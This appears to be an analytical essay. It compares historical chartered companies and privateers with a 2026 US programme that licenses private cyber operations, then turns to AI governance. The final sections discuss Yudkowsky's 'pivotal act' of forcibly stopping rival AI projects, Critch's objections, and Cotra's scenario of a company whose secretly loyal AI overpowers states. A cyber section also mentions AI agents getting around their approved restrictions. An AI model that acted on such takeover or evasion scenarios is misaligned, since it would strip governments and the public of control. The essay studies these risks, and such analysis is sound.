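For a long time, however, foreign pressure did not end privateering. Catherine II of Russia organised a league of neutral countries against British seizures in 1780, and its members agreed to use force if necessary. Thomson concedes that such protests produced only tighter rules until Britain decided privateering was a problem.

She also finds that a company's uncertain legal position troubled European governments when it got in the way of dealings between states, while its violence did not trouble them much. The English East India Company held Bombay from the Crown, Madras from Indian rulers and Bengal by conquest, and it controlled the Carnatic through a ruler who kept the title. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that because of this arrangement "many difficulties arise in all negotiations with foreign nations". Parliament formally asserted the Crown's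 sovereignty in 1813, and France and the Netherlands acknowledged it in treaties the following year.

This explains the Crown's formal claim to sovereignty in 1813 better than it explains why the East India Company lost its powers. Parliament began supervising the Company in 1773 because it was insolvent, and left it governing India until 1858.

Thomson's account explains Rupert's Land better. The United States came out of its Civil War with a large army and cancelled its trade treaty with Canada. In 1866 the Fenians, Irish nationalists who hoped to free Ireland by attacking Britain's North American provinces, gathered on the border. The Hudson's Bay Company could not defend the territory, and Britain wanted a government there that could settle it before the Americans did.

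### Stronger states and larger navies

Phillips and Sharman start from the weakness of early modern states. A king in 1600 might want trade and territory on the other side of the world, but he had few officials to send and no good way to supervise them, so a company did the work instead. By the middle of the nineteenth century, European governments had the revenue, ships and administrators to rule distant places themselves. People in Britain had also come to think of government as public and trade as private, so a company that taxed its customers seemed anomalous.

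One of these two claims could be right and the other wrong. If state strength was decisive, weak states should have had to tolerate their companies, and strong ones should have replaced them. James I of England does not fit this pattern neatly. He licensed the Virginia Company in 1606 to found a colony in North America. According to Thomson, the company's leaders planned a freer government for the colony than England itself had, and the king imprisoned the company's head and revoked its patent in 1624. James was a weak king by later standards, but he could take over one small settlement, though he could not have governed a territory the size of Bengal.

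Governments were still granting companies charters to rule territory in the 1880s. If ideas about public and private power had been decisive, governments should have stopped doing so once those ideas took hold.

In *The De-Privatization of American Warfare* (2007), the legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo argues that the United States gave up privateers because it acquired a professional navy that made them unnecessary. His account fits the dates, since the country relied on privateers in 1812, when its navy was tiny, and licensed none in 1898, when it had a modern steel fleet. Official policy lagged behind practice, as the government still refused to renounce privateering by treaty.

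Parrillo's explanation does not apply to Britain, which had the strongest navy in the world for much of the eighteenth century but still commissioned privateers in every major war. A government with a large navy may not need privateers, but it will not necessarily stop using them while they cost it nothing.

### Undivided sovereignty

Swati Srivastava offers another explanation in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*. The East India Company's minutes and petitions suggest that it came to claim its authority as its own right. Srivastava argues that this forced the British state to insist that sovereignty could not be shared. In 1772 William Bolts, a former Company employee, found it ridiculous to give "mere traders" unlimited authority over the people of Bengal. The next year Parliament resolved that the Company's powers belonged to the state.

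The order of events is right, but Parliament was also dealing with an insolvent company that wanted a loan, so it would have had reason to assert control even if the directors had claimed fewer rights. A better test is whether states also took powers back from companies that never claimed to hold them independently of the state. The Hudson's Bay Company made no such claim, and according to Thomson it had wanted for decades to be rid of the cost of governing Red River.

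### The sceptics on privateering

Some writers think privateering worked well and ended because the ban suited the powers with large navies, not because it had become intolerable. Lord Palmerston, the British prime minister in 1856, made much the same argument in a letter to Queen Victoria, which Thomson quotes. Britain had the most merchant shipping for privateers to attack and the largest navy to do the work of privateers, so Britain would "find it for her Interest to join in an agreement to abolish Privateering". He remembered that in the last war with France, French privateers had hurt British trade even though the French navy was confined to port.

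The sceptics can be right only if privateering was still useful in 1856. By then it had become less attractive to British investors. Hillmann and Gathmann conclude that the growth of overseas trade reduced British privateering as much as the growth of naval power did, because merchants had better uses for their ships. But the decline in British privateering did not protect Britain from American or Russian privateers, and the government feared both.

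Tabarrok blames the American bounty for ships that privateers claimed to have sunk, but Congress could have repealed the bounty, so it cannot explain why the country gave up privateers altogether. Palmerston's letter is much stronger evidence, because he approved the British side of the bargain and gave his reasons at the time.

### Back to the charter, 1881

Thomson writes that once states began to take control of violence beyond their borders, the momentum "did not allow for the reversal of state control". The company charters of the 1880s are a hard test of that claim. In November 1881 William Gladstone's government chartered the British North Borneo Company. Britain chartered three more companies, for the Niger in 1886, East Africa in 1888 and southern Africa in 1889. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, gave imperial letters of protection to companies in East Africa and New Guinea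 in 1885.

Governments returned to chartered companies because they were competing for territory that they did not want to pay for. France might take the Niger if Britain did nothing, but sending officials and soldiers would force ministers to ask Parliament for money. A company could sign treaties with local rulers and hoist a flag at its shareholders' expense. Bismarck had the same difficulty with the Reichstag, the German parliament, and said openly that he wanted merchants rather than officials to run the colonies. *The state we're in*, a Whites Writing Whiteness essay from the University of Edinburgh, calls company rule "imperialism on the cheap and at remove" and finds that the companies of the later nineteenth century had largely the same characteristics as the older ones.

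The revival of company rule counts against the idea that a new distinction between public and private power had made it unacceptable. Phillips and Sharman include the revival in their own history and treat it as brief, but it began only a generation after the British government had condemned company rule in India.

The new charters were stricter, however. The North Borneo company had to remain British, follow the government's advice in its dealings with foreign powers, and get approval for the person it sent out to govern. It could not create a general trade monopoly. None of the British charters of the 1880s let a company make war for its own advantage, as the Hudson's Bay Company's charter of 1670 had. The terms of the charters therefore support a weaker version of Thomson's claim, but they don't show how the companies used their armed men in practice.

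### Two companies that ran out of money or soldiers

The Imperial British East Africa Company, chaired by the patriotic shipowner William Mackinnon, had far too little capital. It leased a strip of coast from the sultan of Zanzibar and was then drawn inland to Uganda, where Britain wanted to keep Germany out. In January 1892 its officer there, Frederick Lugard, armed the Protestant side in a civil war against Catholics whom French missionaries had converted. France complained, and the British government eventually paid the French mission £10,000.

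By then the company could not afford to stay. It withdrew from Uganda in 1893, and the British government declared a protectorate the following year. In 1895 the company gave up its remaining territory for £250,000. Britain had chartered the company, but the sultan of Zanzibar's government, which had leased land to it, supplied £200,000 of this sum.

The Royal Niger Company was much better run. Its founder, George Goldie, had merged the British firms on the lower Niger. Its charter forbade a monopoly, but he got round this with licences and duties that in practice excluded most competitors. They also shut out the people of Brass, in the Niger delta, whom the company treated as foreigners. The Brass people had lived for generations by carrying palm oil between the interior and European ships.

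In January 1895 the men of Brass attacked the Royal Niger Company's port at Akassa, killed many of its African workers and captured others, some of whom they later killed. The Royal Navy burned their capital, Nembe, in retaliation. The British government sent Sir John Kirk to investigate, and he confirmed that the company's rules had kept the Brass people out of their old markets. The company changed little and kept its charter.

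The Royal Niger Company lost its charter after it failed to keep the French out of territory it claimed. French expeditions entered land west of the Niger in 1897, and the company had too few soldiers to remove them, so Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, had to raise an imperial force. Once Britain was paying for the soldiers, it had little reason to let the company keep the taxes. Britain settled the border with France in 1898 and took over the company's territory on 1 January 1900, paying it £865,000. The company continued as a trading firm.

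This supports both Thomson's explanation and Phillips and Sharman's. The complaints of the Brass people had not been enough to make Britain act, but rivalry with another European state exposed the problem, and the British state was now strong enough to solve it by taking over.

### Rhodes and the Jameson Raid

Cecil Rhodes founded the British South Africa Company, which governed what are now Zimbabwe and Zambia. It began with a mining concession from Lobengula, king of the Ndebele, that gave it no right to rule. In *Sovereign Corporations*, Paci (2026) places the claim that the company acted lawfully first among the "short-lived myths" of its early years.

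In 1893 the company invaded Lobengula's kingdom. Its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, promised each volunteer a farm of about 6,000 acres, some gold claims and a share of the captured cattle. Privateers had also received a share of what they captured, but only after a court ruled the capture lawful. Jameson's volunteers needed no such ruling. They had machine guns and won within a few months.

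Rhodes then turned to the South African Republic (the Transvaal), an independent Boer state with the richest gold mines in the world. While he was both prime minister of the Cape Colony and a director of the company, he secretly helped plan a rising by British and other foreign residents in Johannesburg. Jameson waited on the border with a force made up largely of company police. The British government had recently let the company take over the strip of land where they were camped, officially to protect a railway.

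The conspirators in Johannesburg lost their nerve, but Jameson rode in anyway on 29 December 1895 with about 500 men. He ignored an order from the British high commissioner to turn back. Boer forces surrounded him, and he surrendered on 2 January 1896.

The raid was what Thomson calls filibustering, a private attack on a country with which one's own government is at peace. It did severe diplomatic damage. The German emperor publicly congratulated Paul Kruger, the Boer president, and Kruger's government demanded more than £1.6 million, including £1 million for moral and intellectual damage. A London court sent Jameson to prison for breaking the law against such expeditions, but he was released within months because of illness. Rhodes resigned as prime minister and left the company's board for a time. A House of Commons committee condemned him in 1897 and cleared Chamberlain, although Rhodes's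 side refused to hand over some of the telegrams. Historians still disagree about how much Chamberlain knew. If he knew a good deal, deniability was still a reason to use a company, as it had been for the rulers Thomson describes three centuries earlier.

The raid also left the company's own territory with few police. After years of losing land and cattle to the company, the Ndebele rebelled in March 1896 and many of the Shona did in June. They killed several hundred settlers, and Britain had to send troops. Many more Africans than settlers died before the fighting ended in 1897.

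A private company had attacked a foreign state and then lost control of the people it ruled. Thomson's theory implies that this should have ended the company's charter, but it did not. Britain placed the company's armed forces under an imperial officer and appointed a resident commissioner to monitor its administration. The company continued to tax and govern for more than 25 years.

The government had taken back the power that caused trouble with other states and left the company to pay for everything else. A minister who wanted to revoke the charter in 1896 would have had to ask Parliament to take on a large colony so unprofitable that the company's shareholders received no dividend until 1924.

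The white settlers finally ended company rule. Whites Writing Whiteness describes settlers as both clients and opponents of the companies that governed them. This description fits Southern Rhodesia, where settlers wanted the company's railways and police but disputed its claim to the land. In 1918 the Privy Council, the highest court for the colonies, ruled that unallotted land belonged to the Crown, although the company could recover its past losses on administration. The ruling removed much of the company's reason to keep governing. In 1922 the voters, nearly all of them white, chose self-government over joining South Africa. Britain took over Southern Rhodesia in 1923 and Northern Rhodesia in 1924, and the company received £3.75 million and kept its mineral rights.

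### The German companies

Bismarck's experiment with company rule failed faster. In August 1888 the German East Africa Company took over administration of the coast from the sultan of Zanzibar. Its officials behaved so arrogantly that the coastal towns revolted within weeks, and the company soon held only two of them. The Reichstag voted two million marks for an expedition, which ministers presented as a campaign against the slave trade. The German state governed the colony directly from 1891 and paid the company annually from customs revenue.

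The New Guinea Company lost money steadily on plantations where disease killed many of its workers. It handed the administration of its territory to the German government for three years, took it back, and gave it up for good in 1899 in exchange for four million marks. Germany took away both companies' powers because they could not administer their territories. Neither had claimed to be a sovereign in its own right.

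### Triggers, delays and compensation

Choosing a date for the first recognised abuse takes some judgment. The table counts from the first official finding or major public failure, except for the Dutch company, where it counts from Dutch insiders' criticism of the conquest of Banda.

| Case | What triggered withdrawal | Time from first recognised abuse | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| British privateering | Diplomatic cost: the threat of war with the United States | 97 years (1759 to 1856) | None to shipowners |
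| Dutch East India Company | Insolvency | 174 years (1622 to 1796) | The Dutch state took over its debts |
| English East India Company | Insolvency brought supervision; revolt ended its rule | 85 years (1773 to 1858) | A guaranteed dividend, then purchase of the stock |
| Hudson's Bay Company | Loss of usefulness, as settlers and American power approached | 52 years (1818 to 1870) | £300,000 and a claim to a twentieth of the farmland |
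| German East Africa Company | Revolt | About 2 years (1888 to 1891) | Annual payments from customs revenue |
| Imperial British East Africa Company | Insolvency | 3 years (1892 to 1895) | £250,000 |
| New Guinea Company | Heavy losses | No clear starting date; 14 years after its charter | 4 million marks |
| Royal Niger Company | Diplomatic cost: rivalry with France | 5 years (1895 to 1900) | £865,000 |
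| British South Africa Company | Loss of usefulness, as settlers sought self-government | About 28 years (1896 to 1924) | £3.75 million and its mineral rights |

The delays were much shorter after 1880, as we would expect from Phillips and Sharman's argument about state strength. A government that could ship troops to East Africa and telegraph their commander did not have to tolerate a failing company for eighty years. North Borneo is an exception. Its company governed until the Japanese invaded during the Second World War, and gave up its territory only in 1946. The company caused Britain few diplomatic problems and covered its own costs.

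North Borneo and Rhodesia suggest that a government could take over only when it was strong enough, and that cost determined whether it wanted to. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a working paper that compares the East India companies with today's private space firms, argues similarly that in the older cases, governments competing with rivals hesitated to restrain their own companies and came to depend on them, and that reform usually waited for a crisis and was expensive. The English East India Company had even become a large holder of the national debt. Most cases in the table fit this view, although ending privateering cost the British Treasury nothing.

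The growth of state power is the strongest of the explanations for the companies' decline, as long as one adds that a government usually needed a bankruptcy, a revolt or a rival at the border before it would pay to use that power. The related claim about public and private spheres does not explain the decline in general; at most it helps explain the stricter charters. Srivastava's argument applies to one company and explains the wording of Parliament's claim better than the transfer of power.

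The sceptics best explain when privateering ended, and the growth of the navy, which Parrillo describes, explains why the United States was able to comply with the ban. Thomson is right that the complaints that mattered came from other states. France obtained £10,000 for its missionaries in Uganda and a settled border on the Niger. Kirk's report was in favour of the people of Brass, but the Royal Niger Company received the £865,000 in compensation.

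## The American return to licensed private force, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 members of Congress introduced bills to revive letters of marque for use against drug cartels and online scammers. Congress still has the constitutional power to grant such letters, and the United States never joined the Declaration of Paris. The bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027. President Trump acted without this legislation on 12 August 2026, when he ordered a programme in which private companies will break into the computers of foreign criminals, with federal officials approving each operation.

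### The strategy of March 2026

Word of such a plan had leaked eight months earlier. Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) described a draft national cyber strategy that would enlist businesses against criminal and state-sponsored hackers, work that intelligence agencies had usually done.

The White House issued the final strategy on 6 March 2026. The law firm Paul Weiss quotes the strategy's promise to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports earlier speculation that the strategy would let companies "hack back", meaning break into their attackers' computers. This would have been close to the medieval letter of marque, which let a robbed merchant recover his loss. But the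 strategy did not expressly authorise hacking back, and American law makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without permission.

Soon afterwards Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, played down the idea. CyberScoop reports that he said at an Auburn University event that he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign". He wanted them to tell the government what threats they were facing. Defense One (2026) found that spring that many federal contractors supported the White House's plan but still had questions about where defence stopped and offence began.

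The August memorandum went well beyond sharing information.

### How an operation would work

The programme belongs to the National Coordination Center in Fairfax, Virginia, part of a multi-agency federal task force against cartels and other foreign criminal groups. Trump's memorandum allows two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a computer system without the owner's permission to collect information. In an effects operation, it disrupts, alters or destroys systems or the data on them.

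Suppose a gang steals from an American bank's customers and keeps its records on a rented server in Rotterdam, and a cybersecurity company wants to wipe the server. The government must first vet the company, which then signs a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. The company may also make a commercial agreement with the bank and use the bank's information about the gang, if it discloses the agreement to the Center.

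The company next writes a proposal that identifies the target. Two directors, one from each department, review it and consult each other. Other agencies, including the State Department and the intelligence services, need a chance to object in case they are already watching the same server. The company may not act until the directors have approved the operation in writing and told it what to do.

Under the White House memorandum, the companies would probably do the hacking themselves, because it defines them as firms that "will be authorized to conduct cyber operations". It also gives the directors power to approve operations "by personnel of their respective departments". Read strictly, that phrase could mean that officials would do the hacking, but it is more likely to be loose drafting.

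The directors may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum does not define "likely", and small risks add up. If each operation had a 2 per cent chance of killing someone, few people would call a death from any one operation likely, but over a hundred operations the chance of at least one death would be about 87 per cent. The notification rule is stricter, because a company must notify the Center immediately if it reasonably believes that an approved operation *may* have any of the results above.

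The target must be a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans or American interests and is neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group is independent of any government unless they have clear intelligence to the contrary, but they still need grounds for thinking it is criminal. Because the rule excludes only groups "wholly" under a government's direction, it could allow an attack on a gang that takes some of its orders from a foreign intelligence service.

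If the company finds it has exceeded what the directors approved, it must stop, limit the intrusion on people's data and tell the Center, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples all concern American people and computers. If the company wiped the wrong server in Rotterdam, it would have to tell the Center, but the memorandum does not require anyone to tell the server's owner.

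### The systems of 1812 and 2026

Privateers operated with much less supervision at sea, but had to face a court before they could be paid.

| | Privateers under the 1812 Act | Companies under the 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissions | The President, under an Act of Congress | Justice or Homeland Security, by contract, on the President's orders |
| Who picks the target | The captain | The company proposes and two officials approve |
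| Who checks the target, and when | A prize court, after the capture | Officials, before the operation |
| Record of what happened | The captain's sworn journal | The company's reports to the Center |
| Bond | $5,000 or $10,000, compulsory | At least $1 million, if the departments require it |
| Pay | Proceeds of condemned prizes | Unresolved in mid-October 2026 |
| What an innocent third party can claim | Return of the property, and damages if the captor lacked probable cause | Nothing under the memorandum; possibly a lawsuit under other laws |

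Checking the target beforehand is better in one respect, because it can prevent a wrongful attack. A prize court could return a Swedish merchant's sugar only after he had gone without it for months. But an official who approves a proposal cannot know whether the company will carry it out properly, and relies heavily on the company's description of the target.

A prize court heard both the captor and the owner of the captured ship, who could present evidence that it was neutral. The owner did not have to start the case, because the captor needed a ruling before he could sell anything. No judge will routinely review the new operations afterwards, and a company has no reason to ask for a review. Its victims will have to bring their own lawsuits, as the victims in the Amiable Nancy case did.

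A merchant captain robbed by a privateer knew which ship had robbed him and could ask to see its commission. Suppose the server in Rotterdam also held a medical clinic's appointment records, and the company destroyed them along with the gang's. The clinic would probably blame criminals and might never learn that the company had a government commission. Companies are supposed to stay hidden during surveillance operations, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) notes that the memorandum has a classified annex.

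If the clinic did find out, it could not sue under the memorandum, because the last clause prevents the document from creating any right enforceable in court against the government "or any other person". Presidents routinely put such clauses in their orders, and this one does not abolish claims under other laws.

Whether those claims would succeed depends on what the directors had approved. Government contractors have often shared the government's immunity for acts it directed, but in a recent case involving the contractor Fluor, the Supreme Court denied this protection for acts the government had not specifically ordered or authorised. If the directors had approved wiping the whole server, the company could argue it was immune, and the clinic might recover nothing. The clinic would have a much better case if the company had wiped the wrong server by mistake.

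The old and new bonds also protect different people. The 1812 bond committed the owners to pay for unlawful damage, while a company in the new programme forfeits its bond if it breaks its contract with the government. The memorandum reserves none of the money for people the company has harmed.

A minimum bond of $1 million would deter some companies much more than others. In 1812 the smaller bond was about a fifth of what it cost to fit out a typical privateer. For a start-up that has spent $5 million preparing for the programme, $1 million is the same proportion. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, it is 0.01 per cent of that revenue. The departments can demand a larger bond or none. If the work is worth keeping, the yearly review of each company may do more than the bond to keep it honest. Similarly, Hejeebu found that bonds mattered less in the East India Company than the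 threat of losing a lucrative position.

### Who will pay the companies

The memorandum does not explain how companies will earn money from the programme. Federal law generally forbids agencies to accept unpaid work, so Cooper and Chertoff, lawyers who advise on cybersecurity and national security, expect the departments to address payment when inviting companies to apply (*White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, 2026).

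If the departments pay a fixed fee, a company gains nothing by attacking a doubtful target once it has the contract. A fee for each operation would reward it for proposing more operations. A share of recovered money would be closest to prize money, and it could be large. Kash Patel, the FBI director, claimed in November that a single campaign against scam centres had seized nearly $17 billion, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). One per cent of that would be nearly $170 million, or about 170 times the minimum bond. The memorandum neither promises companies such a share nor forbids it.

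A company might also have private clients with an interest in the target. The memorandum lets companies make commercial agreements with businesses that supply information about threats, but does not specify which side pays. If a bank hired the company in the example to pursue the gang, the company would have to satisfy the bank while obeying the government. The disclosure rule would let officials see this conflict of interest but would not remove it.

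### Speed and scale

The administration's case begins with the more than $20.8 billion that American consumers reported losing to cybercrime in 2025, a figure from its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*. The administration blames outdated rules, poor coordination between agencies and the lack of serious consequences for the criminals. According to the memorandum, American companies have the speed, scale and capacity to give the country an advantage. Congress had similar reasons for using privateers in 1812, when private owners had ready ships that the navy lacked.

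Extra capacity is the stronger part of this case. Many victims lost their savings to gangs abroad, where American police cannot simply arrest anyone. A government short of skilled hackers could hire people who already track these gangs for a living.

Speed is harder to reconcile with the approval process. Cooper and Chertoff point out that the first Trump administration scrapped an earlier system of consultation between agencies in 2018 so that military commanders could run cyber operations more freely. The new programme brings back a similar system.

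Even a well-run office would struggle if the programme grew. If twenty companies each proposed one operation a week, the two directors would have to decide four cases every working day, and each case might involve technical evidence about computers in several countries. Under the memorandum, the Center is to use automation where appropriate. Software could help sort proposals, but if the directors came to rely on its recommendations, their written approval would be a much weaker safeguard.

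### Wrong targets and retaliation

Critics worry most about mistaken identity. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reported warnings about escalation and about attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack. A privateer captain could at least examine a ship's papers and question its crew before deciding it was an enemy. Hackers often work through other people's computers, so a company tracing a gang may find only a chain of hijacked machines that ends at, for example, a school's computer.

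Retaliation is another danger. The law firm Steptoe thinks that operations against criminals could provoke foreign governments that work with those criminals to expand their own cyberattacks, and that companies in the programme could become targets. The rule about state links increases this risk because it allows attacks in doubtful cases.

Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* compares the programme with China's revision of its National Defense Mobilization Law sixteen days later, the first since 2010. The two may be largely unrelated, since sixteen days is very little time to rewrite a defence law. But China and other countries could cite the American programme if they wanted to license their own hackers.

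### The companies' own legal risks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, exempts lawful investigations and intelligence work by law enforcement agencies, and the programme relies on this exception. No court has squarely decided whether it protects a private company working for such an agency. A company's claim to the exception weakens the more independently it acts, which is presumably why the memorandum repeatedly requires federal control.

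Even if the exception holds, it covers only one federal statute. American states have their own computer crime laws, and so do the countries where the targets are. An employee who helped to wipe the server in Rotterdam might be safe from prosecution in Virginia but not in the Netherlands. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* lists further gaps, including no protection from civil claims for collateral damage. If prosecutors charged members of the gang, the defendants might also be entitled to evidence about how the company got into their computers, which could expose its tools and staff. Such a trial would let a judge examine the operation, but only if the government had caught someone.

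AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction, add to these risks. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to outpace human oversight and says using them makes an operation more likely to exceed its approved limits. The company might then forfeit its bond. Cooper and Chertoff conclude that it might also lose its immunity, because an agent that gets around its restrictions is by definition acting outside government supervision. Privateer owners could likewise be liable for abuses they had neither ordered nor known about.

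Much of the published analysis comes from law firms whose clients may want to join, so it concentrates on what could happen to the companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy asks broader questions, including who will protect companies when an approved operation damages other people's systems, and whether participants will count as government agents. If they do, the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, might bind them too.

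### Contractors or privateers

Fair Observer calls the programme privateering, but most of the legal commentators disagree. Cooper and Chertoff think it is closer to ordinary defence contracting than to earlier proposals for companies to hack back on their own. They expect most participants to be established defence contractors and small specialist firms. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* stresses that companies may act only with the government's express approval and under its direction.

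They are right about the text of the memorandum. A privateer captain chose his own targets within a class that Congress had named, whereas these companies need written permission for each attack. In Feldman's terms, the companies supply force that the government authorises.

The companies' role in proposing targets weakens this description somewhat. They are contractors if officials reject many proposals and investigate the rest themselves, but if officials approve nearly everything on the companies' evidence, the companies in practice choose the targets, regardless of the contract's terms. Payment matters just as much, because a company that kept part of what it recovered would have the privateer's main incentive without the prize court that was meant to restrain privateers.

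### After the October deadline

The memorandum did not authorise any particular operation, and ComplexDiscovery reported in August that the government had announced none. The think tank CSIS, in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, said the memorandum lacked details that would determine whether the effort succeeded. The directors had until 11 October to agree on operating procedures that would supply many of those details, but the memorandum did not require them to publish the procedures.

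On 15 October DiMolfetta reported that payment and protection for the companies were still unresolved. A week later, lawyers warned possible participants about this in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (2026). A cautious company would have had little reason to sign up before knowing what it would earn and who would defend it in court.

In November the same task force opened the Threat Disruption Center, a separate unit that asks much less of private companies. Help Net Security's *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash* (2026) explains that investigators pass intelligence to companies, which can pause a victim's payment, take down a malicious website or ban a scammer's account under their own terms of service. Government agencies handle prosecutions and ask courts to authorise seizures.

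These companies act on their own services and do not need to break into anyone else's computer, so they avoid most of the legal problems with the August programme. A bank can stop a customer's transfer but cannot reach the gang's server in Rotterdam. This approach could still prevent many losses without giving a private company any power to attack.

The directors of the August programme must deliver their first status report to the president's homeland security adviser and the national cyber director by 8 February 2027. The memorandum does not require the recipients to share it with Congress or the public. Trump removed Cairncross as national cyber director in November, and reports differ on who replaced him. Republic World's *White House Appoints Kirsten Davies as Acting Cyber Chief* says that Davies, previously the Pentagon's chief information officer, became acting director. Townhall says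 that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was filling in and that Davies was the nominee for the permanent post.

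## What the precedents say about an AI company enforcing rules on others

The companies in the August 2026 programme may attack only foreign criminals, and only after officials approve the operation. In a pivotal act, one AI developer would decide, without official approval, to stop all the others, most of which would have broken no law. This would be quasi-sovereign enforcement, in which a private body uses coercion normally reserved to states against parties who never agreed to its authority.

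### Yudkowsky's case for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. He writes that the chips for training AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that the large developers would only postpone the danger if they all agreed to hold back, because weaker groups gain the same ability over time.

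Yudkowsky argues that building one safe system is not enough, because another developer could still build one that kills everyone. While only a few developers have AGI, one of them must use it for a "pivotal act", meaning something large enough to stop anyone else from building such a system. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips used for AI, though he says the real act would need slightly less power. He uses this example because every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, and he can truthfully say he does not advocate this one.

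*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes a definition of pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later", so disabling one competitor for a few months would not count.

Yudkowsky thinks a pivotal act would be dangerous, because any system able to stop every other AGI project could also kill everyone. Its builders would have to get it right on the first dangerous attempt. Because he thinks the alternative is almost certain extinction, he would still accept a system that stopped the other projects with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, though nobody outside the developer would have agreed to that risk.

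### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, another AI safety writer, agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that the world should not let unsafe projects keep running. But he doesn't think the first company to build AGI should shut them down by force. He thinks the company could show its technology to influential outsiders before it got that far, and they could then help write rules.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he also argues that merely planning such an act does harm. The plan would frighten other companies into trying to act first. The company would need employees willing to violate other people's property and other countries' borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might steal a system and use it against him.

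Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which several states and companies each make part of the change. For example, they might together make the internet much more secure and install devices that could disable any hardware running an AI that had escaped control.

Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run these devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and that Critch's plan sounded milder because it was vague.

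He is right about the coercion, which would be just as real if ten governments ordered it. But Critch objects mainly to one institution giving the order. A company could decide on its own that a target was dangerous, whereas ten governments would have to persuade one another.

### What the leading developers ask for

Critch wrote in 2022 that no successful AI company aimed to carry out a pivotal act on its own. In 2026, two leading companies publicly asked governments to take more control.

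Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the more specific request in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed, subject to protections against political favouritism.

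In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He also wants governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop.

Neither company asked for power over its competitors. But strict rules can favour the companies best able to afford to comply, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance.

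### The usual East India Company comparison

Most writers who compare technology companies with the East India Company worry about market and political power. William Dalrymple points out in DT Next that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, is worth over $5 trillion, roughly the annual output of Germany. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's size, because a company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while a country's annual output covers only one year.

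Dalrymple's figures on shipping and rockets are more telling. The East India Company carried about three-quarters of the tonnage between Europe and Asia in the 1820s, and SpaceX now launches about three-quarters of everything put into orbit. He accepts that the technology companies have no standing armies and have conquered no territory. According to Common Dreams, he thinks governments still have the tools to break up such power but lack the nerve.

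Allison Stanger's comparison in The Jackpot's *The AI Raj* is about private firms taking over public functions. She describes how Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency began with access to federal payment systems and, within weeks, reportedly gained the ability to alter government databases. Her claim that few people at the time noticed the East India Company becoming a ruler is hard to believe, since Parliament inquired into the Company's Indian revenues only two years after the Company received the diwani.

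*The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that when countries depend on foreign AI systems they cannot audit, copy or refuse, the supplier gradually gains the power to set the rules. Its proposed remedies include fairer access to computing power, compulsory transparency and a guaranteed right to switch suppliers.

These remedies suit customers who have become too dependent, but they would not help a developer whose work a competitor had forcibly shut down, because the developer was never a customer and has no contract to leave.

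### How a company could outgrow the state

Ajeya Cotra explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) how market power could turn into coercive power if one company got far enough ahead. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. The leading companies are now within a few months of one another, so an army that distrusts one company's system can use another's. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could mean a far larger difference in capability.

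If capability on some measure doubles every six months, a company with a three-month lead is about 40 per cent ahead of its nearest competitor. If research speeds up until capability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes the company about 90 times as capable as that competitor.

At that point, the leading company's AI might be the only system able to defend anyone against an attack by that same AI. The police and the army would depend on the company, and if it had secretly trained its systems to obey its own executives, those executives would in effect control the government. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

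Cotra suggests requiring a company to sell any model that it uses internally and to train its models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the company would need to check that it was doing both.

The first rule, a duty to sell the model to anyone, would also have prevented a security precaution that Anthropic took in spring 2026. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because it could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems first.

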